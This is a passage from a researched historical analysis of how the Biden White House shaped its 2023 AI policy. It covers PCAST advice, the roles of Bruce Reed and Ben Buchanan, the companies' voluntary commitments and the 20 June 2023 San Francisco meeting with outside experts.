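The council approved the report unanimously and released it on 29 April (PCAST, 2024). The report mainly recommended sharing computing power, data and models more widely, opening more federal data to approved researchers, and supporting collaboration between universities, companies and government laboratories. It also asked scientists to adopt principles of responsible use and to experiment with AI in their everyday work. In *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, McKenzie (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics's Science Policy News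 service that the council wanted AI to support human scientists, not replace them.

In their letter to Biden at the front of PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), members acknowledged the dangers of biased training data, heavy energy use, faulty science and AI that people could easily use for malicious purposes. They did not turn the last concern into a recommendation on weapons or disinformation.

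Members briefly raised two other worries in the public discussion before the vote. Cooper, who was not in the working group, asked about problems with using AI to inform public policy. Levin replied that the data behind facial recognition might not represent all populations equally, and said that fairness had been a major topic for the group. Horvitz brought up biosecurity. He said that OSTP, the National Security Council and the federal standards institute NIST would consider new ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker could use to build a dangerous virus.

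The working group does not appear to have published any advice on deception or catastrophic risk, although public comments had raised deception. Such advice would have had difficulty influencing the executive order. The comment period closed on 1 August, less than three months before Biden signed the order, and a report would have needed drafting, a public session and a vote.

Another PCAST working group, announced in March 2023, studied how physical systems could survive cyberattacks and other digital failures, whether or not AI was involved. The Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, urged it to revive a set of 15 national disaster scenarios that the Department of Homeland Security had once used for planning. The working group did not address the possibility that an AI system itself might become uncontrollable.

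The generative AI group probably did more work on deception than appears in its report. The slides list 21 people it consulted, including Andy Parsons of Adobe and Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, who work on tracing the origin of digital media, and Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in detecting fake images. Their expertise has little to do with materials science or cosmology, so the group most likely spoke to them while it was still studying disinformation. Anandkumar is the only one of the six May speakers on the list.

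The group also consulted five members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a separate body that advises the president. In October 2023, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* argued that fears of extinction should not distract from AI's existing risks or its benefits to society. PCAST published no comparable statement.

The list also includes Ben Buchanan, who was then on the National Security Council staff and was helping to write the executive order. The slides do not include a date or description of the group's conversation with him. If it took place before the order was finished, some of what the group had learned about fakes could have reached the White House without a report.

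## How did Bruce Reed and Ben Buchanan turn advice into policy?

By the spring of 2023, many people were advising Biden on AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff whom Biden had put in charge of AI strategy, had to turn their advice into something the president could sign. Ben Buchanan supplied much of the technical knowledge. Reed came to AI from disputes over social media and children's privacy, and Buchanan from the study of hacking and competition with China, so they stressed different dangers.

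### Reed's path from children's privacy to AI

Reed doesn't claim to be a technologist. He said in Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, a podcast interview apparently recorded in autumn 2025, that he had an English degree and became interested in technology as a parent. His children were growing up when the iPhone and social media arrived, and he and his wife struggled to decide what to allow. He noticed that parents in both parties had the same problem.

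Reed already had experience negotiating rules with the companies that would have to follow them. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for families. He was a lead negotiator of the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). A proposed ballot initiative had pushed the state toward that law, and Reuters reported that Reed negotiated with legislators and the technology industry for the initiative's backers. Alastair Mactaggart, the real estate developer who wrote the initiative, said Reed's input had satisfied Apple, although PYMNTS noted that most technology companies protested.

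He could also be much harsher about the industry. In 2020 he co-wrote a book chapter on Section 230, the federal law that shields internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. The chapter called the law "an enemy of children" and blamed it for encouraging hate and abuse.

Reed drew on the comparison with social media in his work on AI. He told Sidecar that people had expected social media to change the world but it had brought out many human weaknesses, and that AI would do the same if people were careless. Biden made a similar comparison when he met his science council in April 2023. Reed may have encouraged this view, but Biden could easily have reached it on his own.

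### The briefing from the Center for Humane Technology

Reed was working for Common Sense Media as an adviser in 2018, when it joined the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit led by the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, in a campaign called Truth About Tech. The campaign criticized social media and pressed companies to make their products less intrusive and less addictive. Reed may not have worked on it himself.

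In the spring of 2023 Harris and his colleagues briefed Reed on AI. The best guide to what they probably told him is a public talk that Harris and Aza Raskin, another founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave on 9 March. *The AI Dilemma*, the center's account of the talk, explains that people in the AI industry had come to it with their concerns. The center saw patterns it knew from social media, such as companies racing one another and business models that exploit human vulnerabilities. It also warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to steer them.

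Reed would have found much of this argument easy to accept, because he already believed that technology companies had released harmful products to children without enough safeguards. The warning about steering went further, since it could apply to a future system that nobody controls as well as to an app that keeps teenagers awake. But Harris and Raskin may have adapted their material for the White House, so we can't tell from the talk how much of the briefing concerned catastrophe.

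Harris soon had a chance to speak to Biden directly. *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* (Boak, 2023) listed him and James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, among the eight experts due to meet the president in San Francisco on 20 June. Reed may well have suggested both men, but they were prominent enough for other officials to have thought of them.

### Buchanan's path from hacking to AI

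Reed recalled that some national security staff had been worrying about AI before ChatGPT appeared, but most officials "didn't see it coming". In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he had started exploring AI in 2014 and 2015, when most of his research was on cyber operations. He found those operations interesting but thought AI would have a broader effect. He wrote two books on cybersecurity and international politics, and directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

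Between 2018 and 2020 Buchanan became convinced that computing power was the key to AI. He was impressed by research on scaling laws, mathematical relationships that predict how much a model will improve when trained with more computing power. Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic published an important paper on these laws in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3 then demonstrated them in practice. That summer Buchanan argued in the journal Foreign Affairs that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. This mattered for policy because computing power depends on advanced chips, and a government can restrict their export.

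Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and worked on chip policy with a small group that included Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan. He credited Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with listening to them while most officials were occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified the controls by citing uses such as modeling nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Buchanan later said the policy made sense whether or not very powerful AI arrived.

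The way Buchanan entered government has drawn criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites government records showing that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and other institutions. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

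CSET had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence policy from inside the government. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

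The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan had also published his argument about computing power before Anthropic existed, so he can't have adopted it to please the company. Cruz's complaint is stronger as a point about access. Donors' money helped build the institution the White House recruited from, and scholars of discrimination or disinformation might have brought different priorities. Buchanan disclosed in the ChinaTalk interview that he now advises Anthropic and other companies, which is reason for some caution about his later praise for the 2023 policies.

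Tammy Haddad, host of the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, dated Buchanan's appointment as special adviser on AI to June 2023. He may have kept a role on the National Security Council staff for a time. The new job brought him closer to the chief of staff's office and to domestic policy, where he said he had more control. He made hiring a priority, and estimated that agencies hired more than a thousand people to work on AI in 2023 and 2024.

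He also looked for projects the government could start quickly. One was the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest to test whether machine learning could find and repair weaknesses in software. The agency had held a similar contest in 2016, when machines could compete against one another but were far worse than the best human hackers.

### Meetings two or three times a week

By June 2023 the office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was preparing a set of federal actions on AI. A White House official told reporters that the most senior officials, or "principals", were meeting two or three times a week, on top of the agencies' daily work. According to MeriTalk, the official added, "We don't want to solve yesterday's problem." Boak reported that the administration also wanted private companies to make commitments on AI's possible risks.

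The White House's list of participants for a different meeting, with company chiefs on 4 May, gives some idea of which offices were involved. It included Reed, Zients, Prabhakar and Sullivan, along with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Economic Council director Lael Brainard, domestic policy adviser Susan Rice, White House counsel Stuart Delery and Biden's longtime adviser Mike Donilon. The list has several security and economic officials but nobody whose main job was enforcing civil-rights law. Rice came closest, since her work included racial equity.

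Security and economic officials may have disagreed in these meetings, since security and economic concerns had already conflicted in the debate over chips. Buchanan favored the most aggressive controls, while Sullivan had to balance them against other concerns. The policy would cut off Nvidia, already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, from much of a huge market. Buchanan was impatient with the process but accepted that such a decision should have to survive serious objections. He remembered that when he made an argument in one meeting, someone replied that he had worked out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice".

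Reed thought AI's novelty made agreement easier because departments had not yet decided which responsibilities to defend. Several Cabinet members were also enthusiastic about what AI could do for their own agencies. Their requests helped lengthen the executive order, which Reed said was the longest in American history as far as his colleagues could tell.

Boak and O'Brien reported in Fortune that Biden's Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings. One took place in October, according to Landers and Barr's ABC News report, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023). Biden urged the departments to work together, and Commerce and Homeland Security led on recommendations about national security. An official also told ABC that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed. Zients, by contrast, remembered Biden demanding unusual speed, although Biden could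 have wanted the work to start quickly and still worried about mistakes.

Politico reported that at a meeting that summer, a Cabinet member asked ChatGPT, "Can you make me a bioweapon?" Business Insider repeated the story. It shows that the fear of AI-assisted weapons had spread beyond specialists, but it doesn't establish that Biden was watching.

The question was also a poor test because companies train chatbots to refuse requests like this one. A model that refused might still have dangerous knowledge, and a more skillful user might still be able to get it. A proper test needs people who understand both biology and the model. Buchanan said the government had biological expertise that the companies lacked, and that the companies had asked for help. He gave this as a reason for creating the AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department that sets standards for testing.

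### From a request in May to promises in July

Reed and Buchanan's first major piece of work was the set of voluntary commitments. The administration had little power to force companies to test their models or label what they produced, and Congress was not close to passing a law. Buchanan told Haddad that Biden and Harris had discussed the need for commitments at the 4 May meeting. White House staff then worked on them with the companies.

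Reed also said the companies needed the government to bring them together, because competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves. "We were the table they could gather around," he said. He recalled that the companies were eager to make the promises because customers would have to trust their products.

Biden announced the result at the White House on 21 July, eleven weeks after the May meeting. The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

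Buchanan described the main promises in his interview with Haddad:

- **Testing:** The companies would have experts try to make their systems misbehave before release, a practice called red teaming. The tests would cover security threats as well as bias and discrimination.
- **Public reports:** They would publish information about the systems they released, often in documents called model cards. Buchanan credited this idea to civil society.
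- **Labels:** Some would develop watermarks or similar methods to help people recognize AI-generated content.

The commitments therefore covered catastrophic risk, civil-rights harms and deception. Under them, companies would also examine whether a model could copy itself, a danger closer to loss of control than any in Prabhakar's public lists.

The promises were hard to enforce. Buchanan said companies had made them to the public, so anyone could hold a company to its word. He pointed to the long testing reports that accompanied new versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Haddad objected that people don't even read their privacy settings. Specialists and journalists do read testing reports, but a company reporting on its own model may leave out the tests that went badly. Buchanan also acknowledged that the government couldn't require companies to use watermarks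 or publicly disclose their training data.

The White House acknowledged that promises were not enough. On the day of the announcement, Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government would need legislation to hire experts and "hold the private sector accountable". Reed told Axios that government would have to do much more. In October, the executive order required some reporting on safety tests.

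Reed later called the commitments the most important things in the order. If he was right, the companies had considerable influence over it, because they helped set the commitments' terms before the rest of the order existed. Their cooperation gave the White House results within weeks and access to knowledge officials lacked. However, a promise probably changes a company's behavior less when the company is eager to make it.

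Buchanan's descriptions of the commitments changed. His June 2024 account included bias, discrimination and watermarks, but in late 2025 he said that "even on the voluntary side", the administration had focused on national security and safety. The earlier account matches the text of the commitments better. He may have described the policy more narrowly in the later interview because he was arguing that the government shouldn't tell chatbots what political views to express.

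### Barack Obama's part

Former President Obama also helped Biden. His White House had published a report on AI in 2016, and he remained interested in the subject. An Obama aide told Landers and Barr that during 2023 Obama met AI industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. He also talked to researchers, advocacy groups and congressional leaders, including Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

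Obama and Biden discussed AI over lunch in June, according to a White House official. Zients called Obama's advice "critical" to the administration's strategy. ABC's headline credited Obama with helping to draft the order, but the report did not identify a provision he wrote or changed. Its details better support the view that he encouraged companies to cooperate and passed on what he learned. All of this comes from people who worked for Obama or Biden and had reason to present the two men as close partners.

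The lunch with Obama matters because few people could advise Biden as a peer. Obama had been raising security and discrimination with the companies, so he may well have raised both with Biden. According to public accounts, the two talked about AI, but those accounts include no further detail.

### Trust, scams and weapons

In 2023 Reed believed that both present and future harms were worth worrying about. His favorite examples were fakes and scams. When he told the Associated Press how Biden had learned about AI, he mentioned false images and voice cloning, which he called "incredible and terrifying". Boak and O'Brien reported that the possibility of such fakes led Biden to make labels and watermarks a priority. Biden also wanted to protect older people from voice-cloning scams.

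Reed told Sidecar that deepfakes "scared the heck out of" Biden because governments and societies depend on trust. Reed also feared what would happen if families could no longer believe a voice on the phone. He said that some of his elderly relatives had received scam calls but were too hard of hearing to fall for them. AI scams had not become as common as he had expected.

He described AI-assisted biological weapons, engineered pandemics and cyberattacks as "theoretical downsides" that could keep people awake at night. He was more concerned in the near term that AI would make social media even more addictive, and he said he continued "to worry most about the loss of trust".

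Reed's current work may explain some of this emphasis. He became head of AI at Common Sense Media in March 2025, and Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that he would lead its new Youth AI Safety Institute. But his interview on the day of the signing had already focused on fakes, so the concern predates his new job. He also still favors the remedy he used in 2023, testing before release. In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) argued that chatbots for children should undergo safety tests as rigorous as crash tests for cars.

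Buchanan has put more weight on catastrophe. He told ChinaTalk that a core purpose of government is to manage "tail risks", unlikely but very severe dangers, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks, that may affect everyone but that nobody else has a reason to prevent. He argued that the order's reporting rules were useful and took little work to follow, citing one chief executive's estimate that compliance took about one employee-day a year. The executive's company was subject to the rules, so it had little reason to understate the burden.

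In 2024 he told Haddad that health care algorithms had discriminated against people of color, and that using AI did not excuse conduct that was already illegal. When she asked about people who believe AI will end the world, and Elon Musk in particular, he said Musk had visited the White House for a good conversation about risks and benefits, though they did not agree on everything. He gave no opinion on extinction.

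Since leaving government, Buchanan has spoken more openly about how powerful AI may become. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, reported that Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade. Later that year, Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, proposed a new arrangement between the government and technology companies. According to Foreign Affairs, they warned that the American way of developing AI was approaching its limits, which could end the country's lead. Buchanan made these statements after two more years of rapid progress, so they are better evidence of what he believed in 2025 than of what he told colleagues in 2023.

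Reed and Buchanan were experienced advisers close to the president, and between them they advocated action against deception and AI-assisted attacks. Neither had made his career in civil rights, although Reed had worked on privacy. Concerns about biased lending or wrongful arrest had to reach the drafting process mainly through other officials and outside groups.

### What the two men told Biden

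Reed's regular contact with Biden is well documented, and the two watched a film about a rogue AI together at Camp David. In interviews, Reed described what alarmed Biden but said almost nothing about what he himself recommended. Reed was so worried about trust that he may well have stressed deepfakes in private, but he may also remember most clearly those of Biden's reactions that he shared.

Other evidence supports his account of Biden's alarm. An official told ABC that during a lesson on AI in April, Biden saw a demonstration of ChatGPT, AI-generated images of himself and his dog, and deepfake videos of himself. Prabhakar said her demonstration was in March and did not mention the videos. Both accounts mention a picture of the dog, which suggests that they describe the same session and that one of the dates is wrong, but Biden may have had more than one lesson.

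Buchanan's contact with Biden is harder to reconstruct. He told Haddad that he was in the Oval Office on 31 October 2023, the day after the signing, when Biden discussed AI legislation with four senators from both parties. He recalled that Biden once talked in the Oval Office about a deepfake of himself that Biden couldn't tell from the real thing. He also said Biden understood the importance of the chip controls "even in private". In the ChinaTalk interview, he attributed his promotions partly to being able to explain AI to busy people, naming "the President, Jake, Bruce Reed".

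This is good evidence that Buchanan sometimes personally explained AI to Biden, but it does not show when he began, how often he did it or which dangers he explained. When Haddad asked Buchanan whether he gave Biden an AI briefing alongside the daily intelligence briefing, Buchanan said only that AI was often part of the intelligence briefing.

Before the order, Buchanan's advice probably reached Biden more often through Reed and Sullivan, who saw the president far more regularly. If so, Biden would have heard much of it in shortened form, after his senior aides had weighed it against other departments' concerns.

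## What was said at the San Francisco meeting of 20 June 2023?

On 20 June 2023, eight experts spoke to Biden about AI in person at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. Most outside advice on AI reached him through his aides. The White House released his opening remarks and a guest list but does not appear to have published a summary of the private discussion. Six of the guests later described the discussion in interviews or articles, and their accounts overlap enough to establish the main subjects.

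### The eight guests

Alex Gangitano of The Hill followed Biden that day on behalf of the wider press, and received the list from the White House as the meeting began. As Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, recorded, Prabhakar and Governor Gavin Newsom of California also attended. The experts were:

- **Tristan Harris**, head of the Center for Humane Technology and a prominent critic of social media companies.
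- **Jim Steyer**, founder of Common Sense Media, who campaigned to protect children from harmful media and technology.
- **Rob Reich**, a Stanford political scientist. He wanted AI developers to adopt a code of responsible conduct, according to Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich*.
- **Joy Buolamwini**, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Her research had exposed racial and gender bias in companies' facial recognition products.
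- **Oren Etzioni**, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and an optimist about the technology. His articles from 2016, listed in AI2's *Oren Etzioni*, include one denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.
- **Jennifer Doudna**, a Berkeley chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doudna (2023), in *The Future of ML in Biology*, predicted that machine learning would transform biological research, with uses in health and climate.
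- **Fei-Fei Li**, a Stanford computer scientist who wanted the government to pay for more AI research at universities.
- **Sal Khan**, founder of the education nonprofit Khan Academy. He hoped to give every student an AI tutor, as described in Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*.

According to The Hill's *Biden meets with AI experts on managing risks* (2023), a White House official told reporters that the guests included people who had spoken out about AI's effects on jobs, children and bias, and about the risks of poor regulation. The official said others understood AI's benefits for education and medicine. This description fits most of the guests, but none of them was mainly an expert on jobs. The official did not mention fakes, which several guests later remembered as a major subject of the meeting.

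The White House did not say who had chosen the guests, though Reed already knew Harris and Steyer. CNN reported that Biden wanted a "non-industry perspective", according to American Presidency Project's *ICYMI* (2023), a White House collection of press coverage from the next day. De Vynck and Lima's *Biden meets with tech company critics on AI* called the guests civil society leaders who had criticized large technology companies. That description fits Harris, Steyer and Buolamwini better than the others. Li, for example, had led AI work at Google Cloud and served on Twitter's board.

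Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, all prominent in the debate over extinction risk, were absent. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had just left Google to speak more openly about AI's dangers. Musk had called for a pause in training advanced systems, and Altman and Hassabis had signed the May statement on extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* mentions Hinton, Musk and Altman only as background.

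Of the eight guests, Harris had spoken most prominently about extinction. At least two others were unconvinced. Etzioni regarded AI as a powerful tool with no will of its own. Li did not fear existential risk and preferred to deal with present problems, according to People of Color in Tech's *Fei-Fei Li Is The AI Pioneer Urging “Moonshot” Funding* (2023), which summarized a Bloomberg interview.

### Biden's remarks and the length of the meeting

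Biden spoke for about four minutes before the press left. He predicted more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty. He said AI already helped people search the internet and avoid traffic, and would change how they teach and learn.

Biden then repeated his April warnings about society, the economy, national security and the harm done by social media, but described no specific threat to national security. He cited two measures on bias, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and his February executive order. He mentioned disinformation only once and named no measure against it. He said Vice President Kamala Harris would meet civil-rights and consumer groups in July.

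Reporters left the room at 1:17 p.m., and Biden's motorcade left the hotel at 2:50, so the private discussion lasted at most 93 minutes. Etzioni put the whole session at about 90 minutes. It probably ran over, because Biden's helicopter was scheduled to take off at 2:30 and the trip from the hotel to takeoff took 22 minutes, so he should have left soon after 2:00. The delay may reflect his interest, but the meeting started 13 minutes late, and he could have had other business at the hotel.

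Etzioni said he had three minutes to present his ideas. If all eight guests had the same, their presentations took less than half an hour, and most of the session was questions and discussion. The guests have described their presentations much more fully than the rest of the session.

Some officials also attended the meeting. Etzioni remembered people from the National Security Council and the "chief of staff". He may have meant Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who rode in the motorcade afterward. Zients and Buchanan are not on the motorcade list, but either could have attended the meeting and traveled separately.

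### Fakes and the election

Tristan Harris described the meeting to NPR later that week. In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, he said the group had talked "a lot about truth, trust and democracy" and that he had focused on this with Biden. He thought AI would greatly worsen the misinformation already spreading on social media. His examples were a fake video in which Biden announced a military draft and a fake photograph of a bombing at the Pentagon. He said such fakes could move the stock market.

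Harris didn't say whether he had used these examples with Biden. Etzioni, a guest on Harris's podcast in October 2024, recalled that Harris had highlighted the Pentagon picture to Biden, along with the danger of a sudden fall in the markets (Center for Humane Technology, *Is It AI?*, 2024).

The discussion changed Etzioni's plans. He told a technology conference that he went into the meeting "pitching an exciting idea" and came out "very scared about deepfakes" (Madrona, *IA Summit 2024*, 2024). He looked for tools that could help the public identify fakes, found very few, and founded a nonprofit, TrueMedia.org, to provide one. He gave the same explanation for his work in CoMotion's *Q&A Start Something with Oren Etzioni*.

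As a founder, Etzioni had reason to tell a good story about how his organization began, and some details had changed by 2024. On the podcast, Harris dated the meeting to July. Etzioni explained his fears by citing a fake recording from Slovakia's election and a fake call in Biden's voice to New Hampshire voters, both of which came after the meeting. But the central part of his story doesn't depend on hindsight, because he had told GeekWire soon after the meeting that one subject was "extreme misinformation, particularly around the election cycle". He worried that nobody could stop a flood of false material in time to protect a close vote.

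Steyer told the Los Angeles Times on the day of the meeting that Biden was very engaged and had talked about AI's possible effect on democracy. Young's *Biden’s Closed-Door Roundtable on AI with Tech Critics* reports Steyer as saying that Biden stressed that AI must not undermine American democracy. The group also discussed how AI could spread misinformation and deepen political divisions. Young's post is a blogger's rewrite of news coverage, so its wording is unreliable, but it agrees with what Steyer told the newspaper.

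### The arrest of Robert Williams

Buolamwini remembered a different emphasis. Before the meeting, she wrote on Twitter that she wanted to discuss harms already affecting ordinary people, such as those seeking housing or medical treatment. Afterward, in Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, she said the conversation had started with AI's effects on real people, "like we saw with Robert Williams".

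In 2020, Detroit police arrested Williams, who is Black, at his home while his wife and two young daughters watched. A facial recognition program had wrongly matched him to a surveillance camera image. He spent 30 hours in jail, according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*. After questioning him, officers said the computer must have made a mistake. This was the first known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a false facial recognition match. Williams later said that he was nowhere near the crime, and that anyone with a driver's license was in effect part of a photo lineup.

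Buolamwini told Democracy Now! that facial recognition programs learn from a large collection of images and are more likely to misidentify people with darker skin if the collection contains too few of them. More varied images could reduce these errors, but she also objected that an accurate system would make it easy for a government to watch everyone. She cited other harms too, including hiring programs that automated sexist practices, and biased algorithms that had deprived people of lifesaving health care.

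TIME's article *Joy Buolamwini* reported that Buolamwini had raised the use of facial recognition and other biometric technology in policing, education and health care. Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as the face or iris. TIME interviewed her by email, so its report may rest on her own account.

Two other guests support her account more independently. Harris told NPR that Buolamwini had represented concerns about discrimination, predictive policing and false identification. In Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), the transcript of a conference in Aspen, Etzioni recalled an exchange about facial recognition. He said somebody told Biden that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a very conservative senator, whose name Etzioni had forgotten, both supported a ban. Biden replied, "Help me, Father. Can there really be such a thing?"

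The speaker was probably Buolamwini, who was calling for a federal moratorium on the technology, but Etzioni didn't say so. Biden's joke was about the unlikely alliance and doesn't show whether he favored a ban.

Buolamwini was also troubled that someone at the meeting had expressed excitement about AI in education. She said the companies whose models were going into such products did not disclose their training data. People had earned as little as one or two dollars an hour labeling disturbing material for these systems. She did not name the person, but Khan seems the most likely, since Khan Academy was promoting its AI tutor, Khanmigo. She also didn't say whether she had objected in front of Biden or only in the interview.

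The same uncertainty applies to her proposals. She told Democracy Now! that the administration should make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies and then seek a law based on it. She also wanted a halt to a facial recognition trial at 25 airports. Harris said the group did not focus on specific regulations, so she may not have had the chance to argue for these proposals in detail.

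### A "moonshot" for public research

Li and Reich used their time to ask for government funding for AI. In an article that Stanford HAI (2023) published ten days later, they wrote that they had told Biden this was "America's moonshot moment for AI" and that the government should invest in it as it had in NASA.

They argued that large companies dominated AI because universities could not afford enough computing power. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant AI systems, universities three and the government none. About 65 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and less than 1 percent into government. Li and Reich supported a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power, and complained that Britain's equivalent proposal was five times as large. In *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden’s AI Meeting*, Li also proposed national laboratories modeled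 on CERN, the European physics center.

Li had made a similar case to Biden's science council in May. She and Reich helped lead a university institute that stood to gain from public funding, but their figures showed a real imbalance. The article also called deepfakes a near-term threat that required careful regulation. It did not say whether they had raised this with Biden.

Among the other guests, Steyer said a couple of people had used the word "moonshot", and Etzioni said several guests had talked about such projects. The San Francisco Chronicle's headline, which the White House reprinted in its press collection, was about a moonshot "to regulate AI". Li and Reich wrote mainly about investment in their article, and warned that stifling innovation could give another country the lead.

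Etzioni proposed developing AI for people with disabilities. He argued that the less well someone can see or walk, the more AI can help. Biden didn't commit to the project and wanted to know that others supported it too. Etzioni had also prepared a proposal to let more foreign AI students and skilled workers stay in the United States, which would cost nothing.

Etzioni found Biden more enthusiastic about medicine, and said the president was passionate about fighting cancer and thought AI could revolutionize biology. Harris also remembered hearing that AI might help develop cancer drugs and address energy and climate problems, but that this would need more public-interest funding.

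Steyer was less hopeful. He told Biden that young people could be the biggest winners or losers from AI, and that it might worsen their mental health. He also told reporters that a few large companies should not be allowed to decide AI's future. A month later, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), he praised Biden's personal leadership but doubted that companies would keep their voluntary commitments.

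Little is known about what Khan and Doudna told Biden. Khan discussed the meeting on television that evening, but the summary of the interview in NBC Bay Area's *A closer look* (2023) mentions only Khanmigo. Doudna does not appear to have described the meeting publicly. She may have encouraged the discussion of cancer and biology, since she knew the most about both, but Li and Biden were also interested in them.

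### Which subjects the accounts confirm

| Subject | Guests who reported it |
|---|---|
| Fakes, misinformation and democracy | Harris, Etzioni, Steyer |
| Public investment in AI | Li, Reich, Steyer, Etzioni, Harris |
| Facial recognition | Buolamwini, Harris, Etzioni |
| Cancer and other medical uses | Harris, Etzioni |
| Robert Williams, and bias in hiring and health care | Buolamwini |
| Excitement about AI in education | Buolamwini |
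| Young people's mental health | Steyer |
| Assistive technology and immigration | Etzioni |
| Competition with China | Etzioni |
| Extinction, loss of control, biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks | Nobody |

The president clearly heard about both deception and discrimination, but nobody reported how long the group spent on each. Deception was slightly more likely to have been the main worry, because Steyer linked it to Biden himself and Etzioni remembered it even though he had arrived with other interests. Harris's account is weaker evidence of this, since he was describing his own topic. But Buolamwini said the conversation began with people whom AI had already harmed, and nobody has contradicted her.

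The guests agreed that Biden took an active part. Etzioni called him focused and witty, and Reich said he was "very engaged" and asked good questions, but neither said what the questions were. People who have just met a president seldom say publicly that he was inattentive, but the length of the meeting gives their praise some support.

Biden doesn't seem to have mentioned AI at the two fundraisers where he spoke that evening, after the meeting. Gangitano's quotations cover China, guns, abortion and climate change but not AI. The quotations are only selections, and the second audience was a group of climate donors, so we can't infer much from this about how much the meeting had impressed him.

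### The missing catastrophes

The six guests' silence about catastrophic risk is fairly good evidence that it was not a major subject. They had different interests and spoke to different journalists, and at least Harris had reason to mention such a discussion. A brief exchange could still have gone unreported, and Doudna, whose field was closest to biological weapons, left no account of the meeting.

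Of the guests, Etzioni came closest to describing a discussion of disaster caused by AI. He recalled concern about competition with China, including its effects on national security, but losing a technological race is a different danger. At Aspen he also discussed AI weapons and the possibility that ChatGPT might give instructions for making bioweapons, though these were his own opinions, not an account of what Biden had heard.

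The moderator says in the Aspen transcript that the open letter calling for AI developers to slow down had also come up. This could suggest that it was discussed with Biden, but he probably meant that it came up earlier in the conference. Etzioni criticized the letter in response, arguing that a six-month pause would only help competitors, and did not say that anyone had discussed it with Biden.

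Harris's choice of subject is the most surprising. In a talk that March, he had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. When NPR's Mary Louise Kelly asked whether he agreed with those researchers, he did not answer directly. He said he didn't want to alarm people, but that the stakes were "incredibly high" and many people inside AI companies did not know how to manage even existing systems safely. Earlier in the interview, he had compared the international cooperation AI needed to the effort to limit nuclear weapons.

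Yet he told Kelly that with Biden he had focused on truth, trust and democracy. He did not explain why. He had only a few minutes to speak and may have thought that a fake video of Biden would be more persuasive than a forecast about future machines, or he may have known that Reed had already heard the broader warning. The guest best placed to warn Biden about extinction apparently spent most of his time on deception, though he may have mentioned extinction too.

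## Did warnings of human extinction reach the president?

None of the San Francisco guests reported a discussion of extinction, but Biden had already publicly described hearing a related fear from scientists. On 1 June 2023, nineteen days before that meeting, he told graduating officers that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning" (Biden, 2023, *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*).

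This remark is the best evidence that warnings about very powerful AI reached Biden, because he was repeating what other people had said, whereas in most of his remarks on AI he gave only his own opinion. He first said there had been 12 scientists and then corrected himself, so he was probably speaking at least partly from memory.

People who fear extinction from AI usually argue that it could come to plan better than humans, that nobody could then stop a system whose goals conflicted with human goals, and that everyone might die as a result. Biden mentioned only the superior planning, and did not say that the scientists feared losing control of AI or expected it to kill anyone. A machine can plan better than people and still obey them, as chess programs do.

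The remark was also brief. Biden called AI "an incredible opportunity, but a lot to deal with" and went straight on to the Air Force's new bomber. Moments earlier he had called climate change an "existential threat", a phrase he did not use for AI.

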